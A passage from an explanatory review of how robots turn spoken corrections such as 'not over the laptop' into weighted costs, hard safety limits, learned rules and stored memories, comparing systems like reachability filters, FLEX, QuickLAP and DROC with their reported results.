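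They also prove that sometimes no weight gives the desired result. In the coffee example, suppose the box is gone and there is a third path, 1.25 metres long, that crosses a corner of the laptop for 0.1 metres, which the person would accept. A rule allowing at most 0.1 metres above the laptop selects this path, because it is the shortest one allowed. A weighted cost never selects it, because the straight path has the lowest cost when w is below 0.75 and the detour does when w is above 0.75. At exactly 0.75, those two paths both cost 1.3, and the corner path costs 1.325.

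A very large weight makes the laptop penalty outweigh everything else in the sum. At w = 100, crossing the laptop costs 40, so the robot would travel up to 40 metres further to keep the cup away from it. The planner will also pass close to the person's face to avoid that crossing if doing so costs only 10. If boxes block every detour, the planner will still send the cup over the laptop, because that is the lowest-cost path left. For the robot to stop and ask instead, the correction has to be a hard limit outside the sum.

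## How does a correction become a limit that the robot may not cross?

To enforce a hard limit, the robot needs software that can override the planner. This software must identify the places the correction forbids. It must also calculate how early to intervene, because a moving robot cannot always stop or turn in time. Santos and colleagues built both parts for their home robot.

### From a sentence to a forbidden area

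The robot starts with a keep-out region made up of the walls and furniture on a map it builds with its sensors. When a person says "Avoid the floor mat and weights", the vision-language model (VLM) receives the current camera image and everything the person has asked for so far, and returns boxes around the objects to avoid. The software works out which floor area the boxes cover and adds it to the keep-out region. It ignores pixels beyond a set distance, because a box around a distant object can also contain free floor.

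### Where it is too late to turn away

A robot can be outside the forbidden area and still be certain to enter it, because it is heading that way and has no room to turn. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds all such states. For this robot, a state is a position and a direction. The method gives each state a value, which is the closest the robot will ever come to the keep-out region from there if it steers as well as it can. Distances inside the region count as negative. Leaving out disturbances, the rule for one time step is:

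value of a state = the smaller of (distance to the region now, best value the robot can reach in one step)

If the value is negative, the robot will enter the region whatever it does. The simulated robot, for example, could not drive slower than 0.1 metres per second or turn faster than one radian (about 57 degrees) per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 10 centimetres. If it is heading straight for the edge of a wide rug, it can no longer avoid the rug once it is less than 10 centimetres away. Santos and colleagues also assume that a disturbance such as a slipping wheel may push the robot the wrong way at up to 0.1 metres per second, which increases this distance to about 26 centimetres.

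The safety filter lets the planner control the robot as long as the value is above a small positive margin, which allows for delays. Below that margin, the filter replaces the planner's command with the one that best keeps the robot away from the region.

To compute the values from scratch, the software sets each state's value to its current distance from the region, then applies the rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. A new correction changes the region, so the software must update the values. But a rug in one corner of a home hardly affects the values in the other rooms, so Santos and colleagues start each update from the previous solution. Only the values near the new area then have to change much.

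### Four robots and a rug

Santos and colleagues first checked how well the inferred areas matched the real ones in two simulated homes. The inferred area was 0.83 times the size of the true one in "floormat and weights" and 4.04 times the size in "exercise station". An area of the right size can still be in the wrong place, and the overlap was fairly low in both homes. The researchers attribute this to the ignored distant pixels and say it had little effect on the driving, which depends mostly on what is nearby.

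They then compared four versions of the robot. Before the robot set off, the person asked it to avoid the weights area in a home gym or a rug in a hallway. The cost to goal is based on the robot's distance from its destination during the trip, so lower is better.

| What the robot knew | Filter | Obeyed the person | Cost to goal (gym) | Cost to goal (hallway) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | No | No | 1.83 | 3.39 |
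| Map only | Yes | No | 1.95 | 3.40 |
| Map and remark | No | No | collision | 3.19 |
| Map and remark | Yes | Yes | 2.10 | 4.06 |

The robot that used the remark but had no filter placed a high penalty on entering the forbidden area. In the hallway it slowed down, found no other route, and drove over the rug, so the penalty failed in the way the previous section described. With the filter, the robot stayed off the rug, but the filter overrode the planner 62% of the time.

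A trial on a real robot had a similar result. The person said "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". Without the remark, the robot crossed the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. With the remark and the filter, it went around and took 26.2 seconds. With the remark but no filter, it collided with an obstacle. These comparisons cover only three scenes, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

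### Corrections that come too late

People often object only when the robot is already close to the thing they care about. To test how the robot handles late corrections, Santos and colleagues gave the gym instruction 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the trip. At 9 seconds, the robot without a filter slowed down but could not turn sharply enough. The robot with the filter avoided the mat as long as the update, which took about 3 seconds, finished in time. At 12 seconds, even the filtered robot entered the area, and the filter then steered it out as fast as possible.

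At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the simulated robot covers 3 metres during the update. The real robot, whose top speed is half that, covers 1.5 metres. If the person also takes one to two seconds to react, as Liu and colleagues estimated, the simulated robot travels 4 to 5 metres between the mistake and the new limit. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 60 centimetres during the update alone.

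Until the update finishes, the filter enforces the old region, so it can let the robot drive onto the rug after the person has objected. A simple remedy would be for the robot to halt as soon as anyone objects and wait for the update. The simulated robot had a minimum speed and could not stop, but the real one could.

Another remedy is to check safety while the robot moves, which avoids the long update needed to compute values for all states in advance. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) describe a filter that simulates, at every control step, what will happen if the robot follows the planner. If the robot would come too close to a forbidden state, the filter tries random sequences of commands and uses the safest one it finds. The faster version does this in about 2 milliseconds, so a new limit applies as soon as the software has interpreted the sentence and located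 the object. However, the filter looks only a short way ahead and may miss a safe manoeuvre, so Feng and colleagues cannot formally guarantee that the robot stays safe. They argue that the risk is small for a robot that can brake to a stop within a few steps.

A third approach is to train a network in advance to estimate the values for many possible constraints. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the classical calculation accounts fully for how the robot moves but is slow to take in new observations. It finds that learned filters come closest to combining a full account of the robot's motion with fast updates. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, such as objects swept into a particular part of a table, and the filter adapts to it without retraining.

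Tabbara and colleagues do the same with sentences like "avoid the milk box". In simulation, an arm that had to move a block hit a forbidden object in 76% of trials without a filter and in 46% with one. The filter also reduced task completion from 100% of trials to 40%. In a separate test, the arm hit the named object in 26% of trials when the filter had seen the object in training and in 52% when it had not. The filter responds to new words without an update, but these collision rates are too high for it to provide a hard limit yet.

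### A guarantee for the wrong region

If the values are up to date and the robot moves as the model assumes, Santos and colleagues' filter guarantees that a robot starting from a safe state stays out of the region. The guarantee covers the region the software inferred, which may not be the one the person meant. For example, if the VLM draws a box around the wrong rug, the filter will keep the robot off that rug instead of the intended one. Santos and colleagues say future work should calibrate the VLM's output, which means measuring its errors and allowing for them.

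Feng and colleagues tested the inferred regions by combining the region inference of Santos and colleagues with their own filter. They ran it five times on each of four instructions, such as "avoid swimming pool". With regions drawn as boxes, the robot respected the instruction in 70% of runs, but it ran out of time in 45% because the region was so large that it blocked the way. When Feng and colleagues traced the outlines of objects instead, the robot respected the instruction in all runs and ran out of time in 5%. In a real office, after the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk", the robot reached its goal with outlines but never with boxes.

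Their system can also express more kinds of limit. A language model fills in a form with the type of constraint, the object, a distance to keep and a maximum speed. "Move slowly near the sofa" then allows the robot near the sofa only at low speed. The model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. Asking is a useful safeguard because a filter cannot detect an incorrect form.

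### Limits written as code

In *Don't Do That!*, Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the limit as a short Python function. The function takes the coordinates of a point and returns "True" if the point is forbidden. For "not over the laptop", it would return "True" for every point above the laptop's outline. Their software, STPR, collects 1,000 forbidden points, adds them to the map as imaginary obstacles, and runs a standard path search. An engineer can read the function and correct it by hand.

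Seffo and colleagues tested STPR in a simulated house with four constraints: staying out of a security camera's view, avoiding a hidden hole, keeping out of the kitchen when an animal is there, and keeping clear of a fireplace's heat. STPR gave the right answer in all ten runs of each scenario. It found a valid path in the hole and fireplace scenarios, and correctly reported that none existed in the camera and kitchen scenarios. A planner that only weighs penalties cannot report that no permitted path exists. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, planned the path itself from an annotated floor plan, it succeeded only in the hole scenario.

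The prompts behind this perfect score already contained the positions and measurements, such as the fireplace's coordinates and heat intensity, so the test left out the step that caused most trouble for the box method. The imaginary obstacles also have gaps between them. With 100 points instead of 1,000, the search let invalid paths through in the camera and fireplace scenarios.

STPR took 12 to 18 seconds in total, nearly all of it to write the function. That is acceptable for a rule given before the robot sets off but far too slow for an objection made while the robot is already moving a cup. STPR also limits only the planned path. It doesn't calculate whether a moving robot can still turn away, and separate software drives the robot. Like the hand-written cost formula of Park and colleagues, the function doesn't account for what the gripper is holding.

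Code can also check events instead of places. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors that check each action before the robot carries it out. From the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", the system records the type of hazard, the two chemicals and the severity. The monitor then blocks any transfer that would mix them.

### Learning the region from repeated objections

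*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can give an error rate for the regions it infers. None of the navigation systems so far can do this, but the method needs many objections instead of one sentence. A person watches the robot repeatedly and stops it whenever its behaviour becomes unsafe. The software stores the state at each stop and treats every state within a certain distance of a stored one as suspect.

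The distance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. For each of the N stored states, the software measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others, and then sorts these distances from smallest to largest. If the user accepts a miss rate of ε, the threshold is the distance at position k in the list:

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

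With 25 stops and an accepted miss rate of 20%, k is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up to 21, so the threshold is the 21st smallest distance. On average over possible sets of stops, the resulting region contains at least 80% of the states at which the person would stop the robot in future. This holds whatever the shape of the true unsafe region.

Feldman and colleagues tried this on a simulated quadcopter that lacked information about some obstacles and crashed in 52% of its flights. The simulator stopped each of these flights at the collision, so no human judgement was involved. With a region learned from 25 crashes, the warning system prevented every collision in 50 test flights. The researchers also used human feedback to make a real quadcopter fly more cautiously, and tested it in 30 flights.

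For spoken corrections, the main obstacle is the number of objections the method needs. With N objections, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). Two objections can guarantee at most one miss in three. Guaranteeing at most one in a hundred takes 99 objections, and few people would repeat a correction such as "keep the coffee away from the laptop" that many times.

The guarantee also holds only if the robot keeps the same way of choosing its actions, starts from similar situations, and faces the same dangers. Moving the laptop to another table changes the dangers, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a region that covered the whole room would never miss anything. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also comparing each new state with states from flights that nobody stopped.

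Agrawal and colleagues also use conformal prediction. They use it to set how similar a situation must be to the user's image before it counts as forbidden. Their guarantee covers that similarity judgement but not the network's estimate of whether the robot can still avoid the situation.

### The space above the laptop

For a robot arm, the forbidden area has to be a volume. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) construct one for an arm carrying a cup of water. A language model takes a list of the objects in the scene and outputs the dangerous combinations, here "above" and "laptop". The software then copies the laptop's measured surface points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets. This forms a pillar above the laptop that the gripper may not enter. The software creates the pillar when the arm carries water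 but not when it carries a dry sponge.

Calculating Hamilton-Jacobi values for such an arm would be very expensive. A grid with 100 steps for each of the home robot's three quantities has a million cells. The same grid for seven joint angles has 100 trillion. Brunke and colleagues avoid the calculation by assuming that the software can set the speed of each joint directly, so the arm can stop almost immediately. They use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the gripper may approach the pillar. In its simplest form, the rule is:

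speed towards the pillar ≤ a × distance to the pillar

If a is 2 per second, the gripper may approach at 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, but only at 2 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre away. The gripper therefore slows down as it nears the boundary and never crosses it. A smaller a makes the arm approach more slowly.

In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a similar pillar with a coffee cup and a laptop. Their software checks several points on a box around the cup, because part of the cup can be above the laptop while the gripper is still beside it. On a real arm, all five runs succeeded without the cup entering the pillar, compared with one in five for ordinary obstacle avoidance. In simulation, 60% of runs with the pillar met this standard, compared with 10%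 for ordinary obstacle avoidance. In another 10% of the simulated runs with the pillar, the arm completed the task but the cup entered the forbidden space, so calling a region forbidden does not make it a hard limit in practice. The system also builds the pillar from a single image taken at the start, so the pillar does not move if someone moves the laptop during the task.

A pillar can also forbid too much. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) describes a laptop with a shelf above it. Carrying water over the shelf is less risky because the shelf would catch a spill, but a simple pillar would extend through the shelf and forbid that path too.

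In all three arm systems, a model infers the danger from the scene without human correction. A spoken "not over the laptop" could supply the same information more directly, because it names the object and the forbidden side. The robot would still have to infer that the rule applies to the coffee and not to the sponge.

The filter can also cause problems if a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the arm. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that each intervention can put the robot in a situation that its training demonstrations did not include. After the filter pushes the arm away from the laptop, the model may be unable to finish delivering the coffee. The paper proposes training the model on more varied demonstrations so that it can carry on after an intervention.

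## How does the robot infer what the speaker cares about?

A speaker who says "not over the laptop" doesn't give a reason, so the robot has to infer it. Some researchers represent the speaker's concern as a rule in logic, and others as a set of weighted features.

### Rules in logic

In *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2019) built an agent (a program that chooses its own actions) to stack ten simulated coloured blocks in a single tower that obeys certain colour rules. The agent starts without knowing the rules or any colour words, and it perceives a block's colour only as three numbers for red, green and blue light. When it makes a mistake, a simulated teacher points at the tower and says, for example, "No, put red blocks on blue blocks".

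That sentence can express either of two rules:

rule 1: for every red block x, there is a blue block y such that x is on y

rule 2: for every blue block y, there is a red block x such that x is on y

Rule 1 restricts the red blocks, so a block of any colour may sit on a blue block. Rule 2 restricts the blue blocks, so a red block may sit anywhere. In speech, the stress would show which rule the teacher means. For example, "put RED blocks on blue blocks" expresses rule 1. But the agent receives written text, and Appelgren and Lascarides note that no speech recogniser at the time could locate the stress accurately.

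The agent instead relies on the corrected action having broken the rule the teacher means. If the agent has just put a red block on one that is not blue, the teacher must mean rule 1, because the move breaks only that rule. If it has put a block that is not red on a blue one, the teacher must mean rule 2.

At first the agent is unsure of the colours too, so it works with probabilities. Say it believes that the upper block is red with a probability of 0.8 and that the lower one is blue with a probability of 0.3. It then compares the two explanations of the correction:

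rule 1 (upper red, lower not blue): 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

rule 2 (upper not red, lower blue): 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Rule 1 therefore has a probability of 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. From this one remark, the agent adds the rule to its goal and also stores the upper block as an example of "red", with a weight of 0.9. When it is too unsure to do this, it asks a question such as "is the top object red?" (Appelgren, 2019, *Teaching Agents Through Correction*).

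A robot could learn the word "laptop" in the same way. If someone says "not over the laptop" while the cup is passing over a flat grey object, the robot can infer that the object is probably the laptop, as long as it allows for the speaker's reaction time.

To measure how much the teacher's words help, Appelgren and Lascarides built a second agent that used only the teacher's "no" and the pointing. For instance, it could infer from a correction that blocks coloured like this one must not go on blocks coloured like that one. A third agent learned only not to repeat a corrected move. All three worked through 50 sets of blocks under each of four combinations of rules.

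The agent that used the words made the fewest mistakes under every combination, and under most of them it was making almost no mistakes by the end. The agent that had only "no" and pointing did that well only when there was a single rule. Even then, it had stored 25 rules about nameless colours such as "C15", while the agent that used the words had stored the one correct rule in a form that a person can read and check.

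The advantage was largest when three rules all mentioned red, because the agent could reuse what it had learned about that word. When three rules shared no colour, the agent had to learn six colour words and did only somewhat better than the one that ignored them. Learning what the words referred to was the slowest part, and real objects are harder to recognise than coloured blocks.

### Teachers who make mistakes

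The simulated teacher in these tests corrected every mistake immediately and never objected to a correct move. Its silence was therefore informative too, because any uncorrected move had to be allowed. People are less reliable, so in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2021) tested teachers who missed some mistakes and objected to some correct moves.

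The original agent treats a correction as proof that its latest move broke a rule. A new version treats it only as evidence, and calculates how likely the teacher is to speak when a rule has been broken and when none has. When the teacher had an error rate of 10% or 25%, the original agent sometimes failed to learn the task and acted almost randomly. The new version also made more mistakes than it did with a perfect teacher, but it rarely failed so badly.

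An error rate of 10% is plausible, given how often people misjudged the robot in the shape-placing study. However, Appelgren and Lascarides gave the new version the teacher's true error rates, which a household robot would have to estimate for each person.

A teacher can easily overlook moves that don't immediately break a rule but make a correct tower impossible, such as using the last blue block while a red one is still on the table. When the teacher never corrected these moves but gave true corrections for others, both versions of the agent made more mistakes while learning, but seemed to reach the same skill in the end as they would have otherwise.

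### Saying the rule or only the case

The teacher in the block experiments always states a general rule, but people often just point out what to do differently this time. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compares these two kinds of feedback in a simulation where an agent assembles toy trucks from parts it has never seen. Some parts fit physically but are wrong for the type of truck it is building.

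All the agents in the main comparison learned the names of the parts. One learned nothing else from corrections. Another also stored each correction as a specific case, such as not using a blue quad cabin for a dump truck when a particular red cabin of another type is available. A third received the general rule, for example "dump trucks have a dumper", and translated it into logic for its planner. Each agent built 40 trucks in each of 30 runs.

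The agent with the general rules made the fewest errors. Storing specific cases did not reliably improve on knowing the names of the parts. The three agents recognised parts about equally well, so the rules must have helped by improving the plans. The teacher was again simulated and followed a fixed script, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would state a useful rule.

The planner never breaks a rule about all parts, such as "all fenders of fire trucks are red". Breaking a rule that requires some part to be present only adds a penalty, because the agent should still build the rest of the truck and ask for help if it cannot yet find a dumper. A hard limit would rule out that partial plan.

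Logical rules can also describe how to do something. In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023), the agent learns from corrections when to handle something "gently". It again starts without the words for the things or the manner.

The correction "Not over the laptop" is closer to a specific case than to a general rule, because the speaker names one object and doesn't mention the coffee, electronics in general or the reason. If specific cases help as little in a kitchen as they did in the truck simulation, the robot has to infer the general concern itself.

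### Why one demonstration fits many rewards

Reward learning approaches this as a problem of estimation. The robot assumes that the person's reward for a motion is a weighted sum of its features, and tries to find the weights. Its evidence often consists of demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along a good path. Because people don't move perfectly, the usual model treats them as noisily rational, which means that they choose better motions more often but not always:

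probability of a motion ∝ exp(reward of the motion)

If there are only two possible paths and one has a reward 1 higher than the other, the model predicts that the person will choose the higher-reward path 73% of the time. With a difference of 3, the probability is 95%. The robot uses this model in reverse, looking for weights that make the demonstrated motions probable.

Many different weights usually do. Suppose that a phone lies beside the laptop and that the person's path passes 20 centimetres further from both than the robot's path does. If the two paths are otherwise equal, the person's path has this advantage:

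difference in reward = 20 × (laptop weight + phone weight)

Only the sum of the weights affects the probability of choosing the path here, so that probability is the same for someone who cares only about the laptop (weights 2 and 0), only about the phone (0 and 2) or equally about both (1 and 1). The probabilities differ only after someone moves the phone to the other side of the table. More demonstrations with other arrangements would let the robot distinguish these preferences, but collecting them takes work, whereas a sentence that names the laptop can let it do so immediately.

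Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Masked IRL), a method from MIT, uses language to discard irrelevant features. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes how one language model compares the demonstrated motion with the shortest possible path and uses the difference to clarify the instruction. For example, it can turn "stay close" into "stay close to the surface of the table". A second model then decides which details of the scene the robot should ignore. The method needs nearly five times less demonstration data. But it starts from an instruction and a demonstration, and ignoring details doesn't help when the robot lacks the feature that the person cares about.

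### Adding, widening and removing features

FLEX, the system that Lee and colleagues present in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can change the set of features the robot tracks in three ways after a correction. They model the speaker as someone who watches the robot's motion, imagines a better one and describes what is wrong. A language model then has to find the set of features that best explains the remark. For example, the person might say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to a robot that tracks its distance to a bowl.

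In the ADD step, the language model checks whether the existing features already cover the remark. They don't, so the model proposes one new feature, the distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it in response to a further query.

In the GENERALIZE step, the language model describes the intention behind the remark in at most two sentences. It then replaces any features that are too narrow for that intention. For example, the distance to the laptop becomes the distance to electronic devices, which include a phone nobody has mentioned. One of the researchers told Chu that language models can generalize this way because they were trained on many accounts of liquid ruining phones and computers.

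In the MASK step, the language model evaluates each feature separately and removes those the robot no longer needs, in this case the distance to the bowl. Removing a feature by mistake can be dangerous if the feature was protecting something.

GENERALIZE runs after ADD because otherwise the new laptop feature would stay narrow. MASK runs last so that it evaluates the features in their final form. With a different order, the system would have to repeat some steps.

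The GENERALIZE step depends on descriptions that the researchers supply. In the coffee scene, they describe the laptop as "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone as "phone", "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". Either "metal" or "electronic" would cover both devices, but a robot that chose "metal" would also keep coffee away from the cutlery. The robot needs the speaker's intention to choose "electronic". In a real kitchen, it would first have to identify such properties from its camera images.

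FLEX learns the weights from demonstrations after each edit, not from the remark. The robot can work out what to measure from "not over the laptop," but not how much the measurement should count, so the person also has to guide the arm.

The way the features are calculated can also weaken a constraint the robot has learned. The example code that Lee and colleagues give the language model adds up how far the gripper intrudes into a 40-centimetre zone around each matching object, then divides by the number of objects. If the generated code does the same, adding a phone and a calculator at the far end of the table reduces the penalty for crossing the laptop to a third. The robot could then start crossing the laptop again, unless new demonstrations raise the feature's weight.

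### How well FLEX works

Lee and colleagues first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding, for example, a stove and a kettle. A fridge in the same kitchen was irrelevant. The correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove". The seven scenarios differed in the features the robot started with, and so in the edits it needed.

The experiments compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE, a system from 2024, can only add features. MFE starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones. USF has a language model rewrite the whole list in a single query. All of them used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and learned the weights from simulated expert demonstrations. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

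| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX had or tied for the best score in every scenario. ALGAE and MFE did well when the scenario needed only the edit they were built for, and much worse when the robot also had to avoid the kettle, which nobody had mentioned. USF could in principle make any edit, but its results were erratic, with a score of 0.64 on the simplest task and 0.99 on a harder one.

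ALGAE's score of only 0.59 in the "add and mask" scenario is puzzling, because adding features is the one thing it can do. If it had added the stove, it would have had the same features as in the "mask" scenario, where it scored 0.95, so it probably failed to add the right feature.

FLEX's steps are less reliable than they appear in the table. In 105 separate trials of each step, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. Many of those edits are probably harmless, such as when ADD creates an unneeded feature that doesn't change the robot's path.

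### Five corrections in a row

Single corrections don't show what happens when edits pile up. Lee and colleagues therefore gave a simulated robot arm sequences of five corrections and rearranged the objects after each one. The arm carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near tissues and paper towels, or a bowling ball near fragile dishes. In the coffee sequence, the person wants to protect all electronics but starts with a mistake:

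1. Only a bowl is on the table, and the person says "Go near the bowl."
2. A laptop appears, and the person says "Don't spill on my laptop."
3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop, so the first remark pulls the cup towards it. The person says "Wait, ignore the bowl now."
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The arm avoids both, and the person says "Good, don't spill on my laptop."
5. Someone has taken the laptop away, and the person says "Don't spill on my phone too."

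The fourth stage shows that a robot can behave correctly despite a wrong inference. An arm that tracks only the laptop also avoids the phone while the two are in the same place, so the person has no reason to object. The mistake becomes visible only when the laptop is gone and the arm carries coffee over the phone.

FLEX learned what the person wanted after one or two corrections and kept performing well across all five stages, including on earlier arrangements. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as the sequence went on, because they added irrelevant features and overfitted to the latest scene. A robot that only adds features may therefore perform worse as it receives more corrections.

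Twelve people then typed their own corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and MFE, five in a row for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and leaving alone what was already right. Between FLEX and MFE, only the ratings for understanding intent differed significantly. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly between FLEX and either of the other two.

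The participants watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically. Lee and colleagues later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right preference by the end of the sequence.

The study tested only preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Each participant saw a goal motion based on a preference the researchers had chosen and described how the robot's motion differed from it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences because it relies on the language model's common sense. For example, if someone protects a laptop because a painted design is drying on its lid, FLEX will probably start protecting phones and leave a wet painting exposed.

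FLEX also ignores remarks about degree. "Stay even further away from the laptop" refers to a feature the robot already has, so FLEX adds no new feature. It also discards the information that this feature should count for more, because it is designed to use language only to choose features.

### Combining a push with a sentence

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language to change the weights themselves. A person pushes the robot, or turns the steering wheel of a partly self-driving car, while explaining why. The push alone is ambiguous. For example, steering away from a traffic cone may also take the car out of its lane and closer to a puddle. A method that learns only from pushes, like that of Bajcsy and colleagues, changes the weights for the cone, the lane and the puddle.

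QuickLAP asks a language model which features the sentence refers to. A second query estimates how much each weight should shift and how confident the model is in that shift, from 0 to 1. Both queries include what the push changed. For a feature that the sentence refers to, and with the scaling constants set to 1, the update is:

change in weight = (u × push + shift) / (u + 1)

u = ((1 − confidence) / confidence)²

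Here "push" is the amount by which the push changed the feature, and u is the uncertainty about the sentence. If the push is 1 and the language model proposes a shift of 3, then at a confidence of 0.9 the weight changes by 2.98, almost the full shift proposed. At 0.5, it changes by 2, halfway between the two. At 0.2, which might suit a vague "Stay away!", it changes by 1.12, close to the value of the push. The weights of features that the sentence doesn't refer to hardly change, so the car doesn't learn a preference for puddles.

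In QuickLAP, the language model can propose a larger weight for a feature that already exists, which would let a robot act on "even further away". But the implementation caps each shift in weight at five times the push. If nobody touches the robot, the cap is zero and the sentence has no effect, so QuickLAP cannot yet learn from a person who calls out "not over the laptop" from across the room. Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by language alone to future work.

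The simulation experiments measured the error between the learned weights and the true ones, after scaling both so that only the features' relative importance counted. The driving scenes had up to six features.

| Task | Push only | QuickLAP | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: cone | 0.69 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Driving: cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Driving: three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.35 | 23% |
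| Driving: four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.21 | 35% |
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.10 | 0.04 | 56% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of over 70%, but only two of the five tasks, both simple driving scenes, reach about that level. The gain is much smaller in the busier scenes, which are more like a cluttered kitchen table.

The error also depended on the wording. Averaged over the driving scenes, it was 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 after "Be careful". Both are well below the 0.51 for pushes alone, so even a vague remark helped. When the language model received the sentence without information about the push, it could not identify what a vague remark referred to, and the error rose.

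A version that used the language model's proposed shift and left the push out of the update was about as accurate as the full system in simulation, but less accurate with real people. In that test, fifteen people without special expertise drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and spoke their explanations. The full system learned more accurate weights than either the language-only version or a version that learned only from pushes, and participants preferred it to both. They found it more understandable and collaborative than the push-only version, though not significantly easier to use.

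This is probably because people didn't talk in terms of the robot's features. The simulated remarks named the cone or hinted at it, while participants said things like "move to the right lane". When the language model gave an uncertain interpretation of such a remark, the push had more influence on the update. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the system avoided the large, incorrect update that the push alone would have caused. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", which the language model interpreted correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

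Participants in this study spoke, so it is better evidence about spoken corrections than the FLEX study, in which they typed. Recording took about a second, transcription took one or two, and the two queries took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds each. The new weights therefore arrived roughly three to six seconds after the person began to speak, and until then the person's push has to keep the cup away from the laptop.

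QuickLAP is also limited to the features its engineers have listed. If distance to the laptop isn't among them, no confidence score or shift can make up for its absence. FLEX can create that feature but cannot learn from the remark how much weight to give it. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest generating features automatically as a next step, which would combine the two approaches.

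## How are corrections remembered and reused in later tasks?

Once a robot has worked out what a correction such as "not over the laptop" means, it has to recall that correction when it is next relevant, perhaps a week later in a different task. Many recent systems store corrections outside the robot's learned policy, as text or code that a language model reads before it plans. Other methods train corrections into the weights of the network that moves the robot. People can read and edit corrections stored as text or code, and adding one requires no retraining. But a stored correction affects the robot's behavior only if the software retrieves it at the right moment and the language model acts on it.

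### Corrections to the plan and corrections to a skill

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents DROC, an early and fairly complete design of this kind. In the paper's example, a person asks a robot arm to put the scissors in the top drawer. The arm reaches for the scissors while the drawer is closed, so the person says "You should open the drawer first". Then the gripper misses the handle, and the person says "Move a little bit to the right" and "a bit more".

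DROC's language model, GPT-4, first decides whether a correction concerns the plan (a list of steps) or a skill (the code for one step). The remark about opening the drawer first concerns the plan, so the model writes a new list of steps. The other two concern a skill, so the model writes new code for the movement. The model also decides how much of the conversation it needs, because "a bit more" makes no sense without the remark before it. Zha and colleagues don't give it the full log because the important parts get lost in a long one.

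When the plan or skill is finished, the model names the kinds of knowledge that would help in similar tasks, then fills in their values from the exchange. For a skill, it records settings such as the grip position and how far to pull the drawer, and for a plan, it records sentences such as "the robot can only grasp one thing at a time". DROC stores both under the name of the task.

Before a new task, DROC's model reads the names of earlier tasks and picks those in the same category. For example, "Pick up the spoon" matches "Pick up the scissors" but not "Open the top drawer". DROC then compares images of the objects and uses the lesson from the task whose object looks most similar. This helps when two drawers have similar names but one has a knob and the other a horizontal handle. DROC can retrieve facts about the robot and the user's preferences for any task, without this selection process.

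Zha and colleagues tested the skills on a real arm, with three of the authors acting as users. The users corrected the robot until it succeeded, changed the objects or their positions, and repeated the task. After two rounds, DROC needed few corrections or none. In the first round, it needed less than half as many as Code as Policies, a system that treats each correction as a new instruction and has no memory. Zha and colleagues attribute this first-round difference to better handling of corrections, so the drop in corrections between rounds is better evidence that the memory helps.

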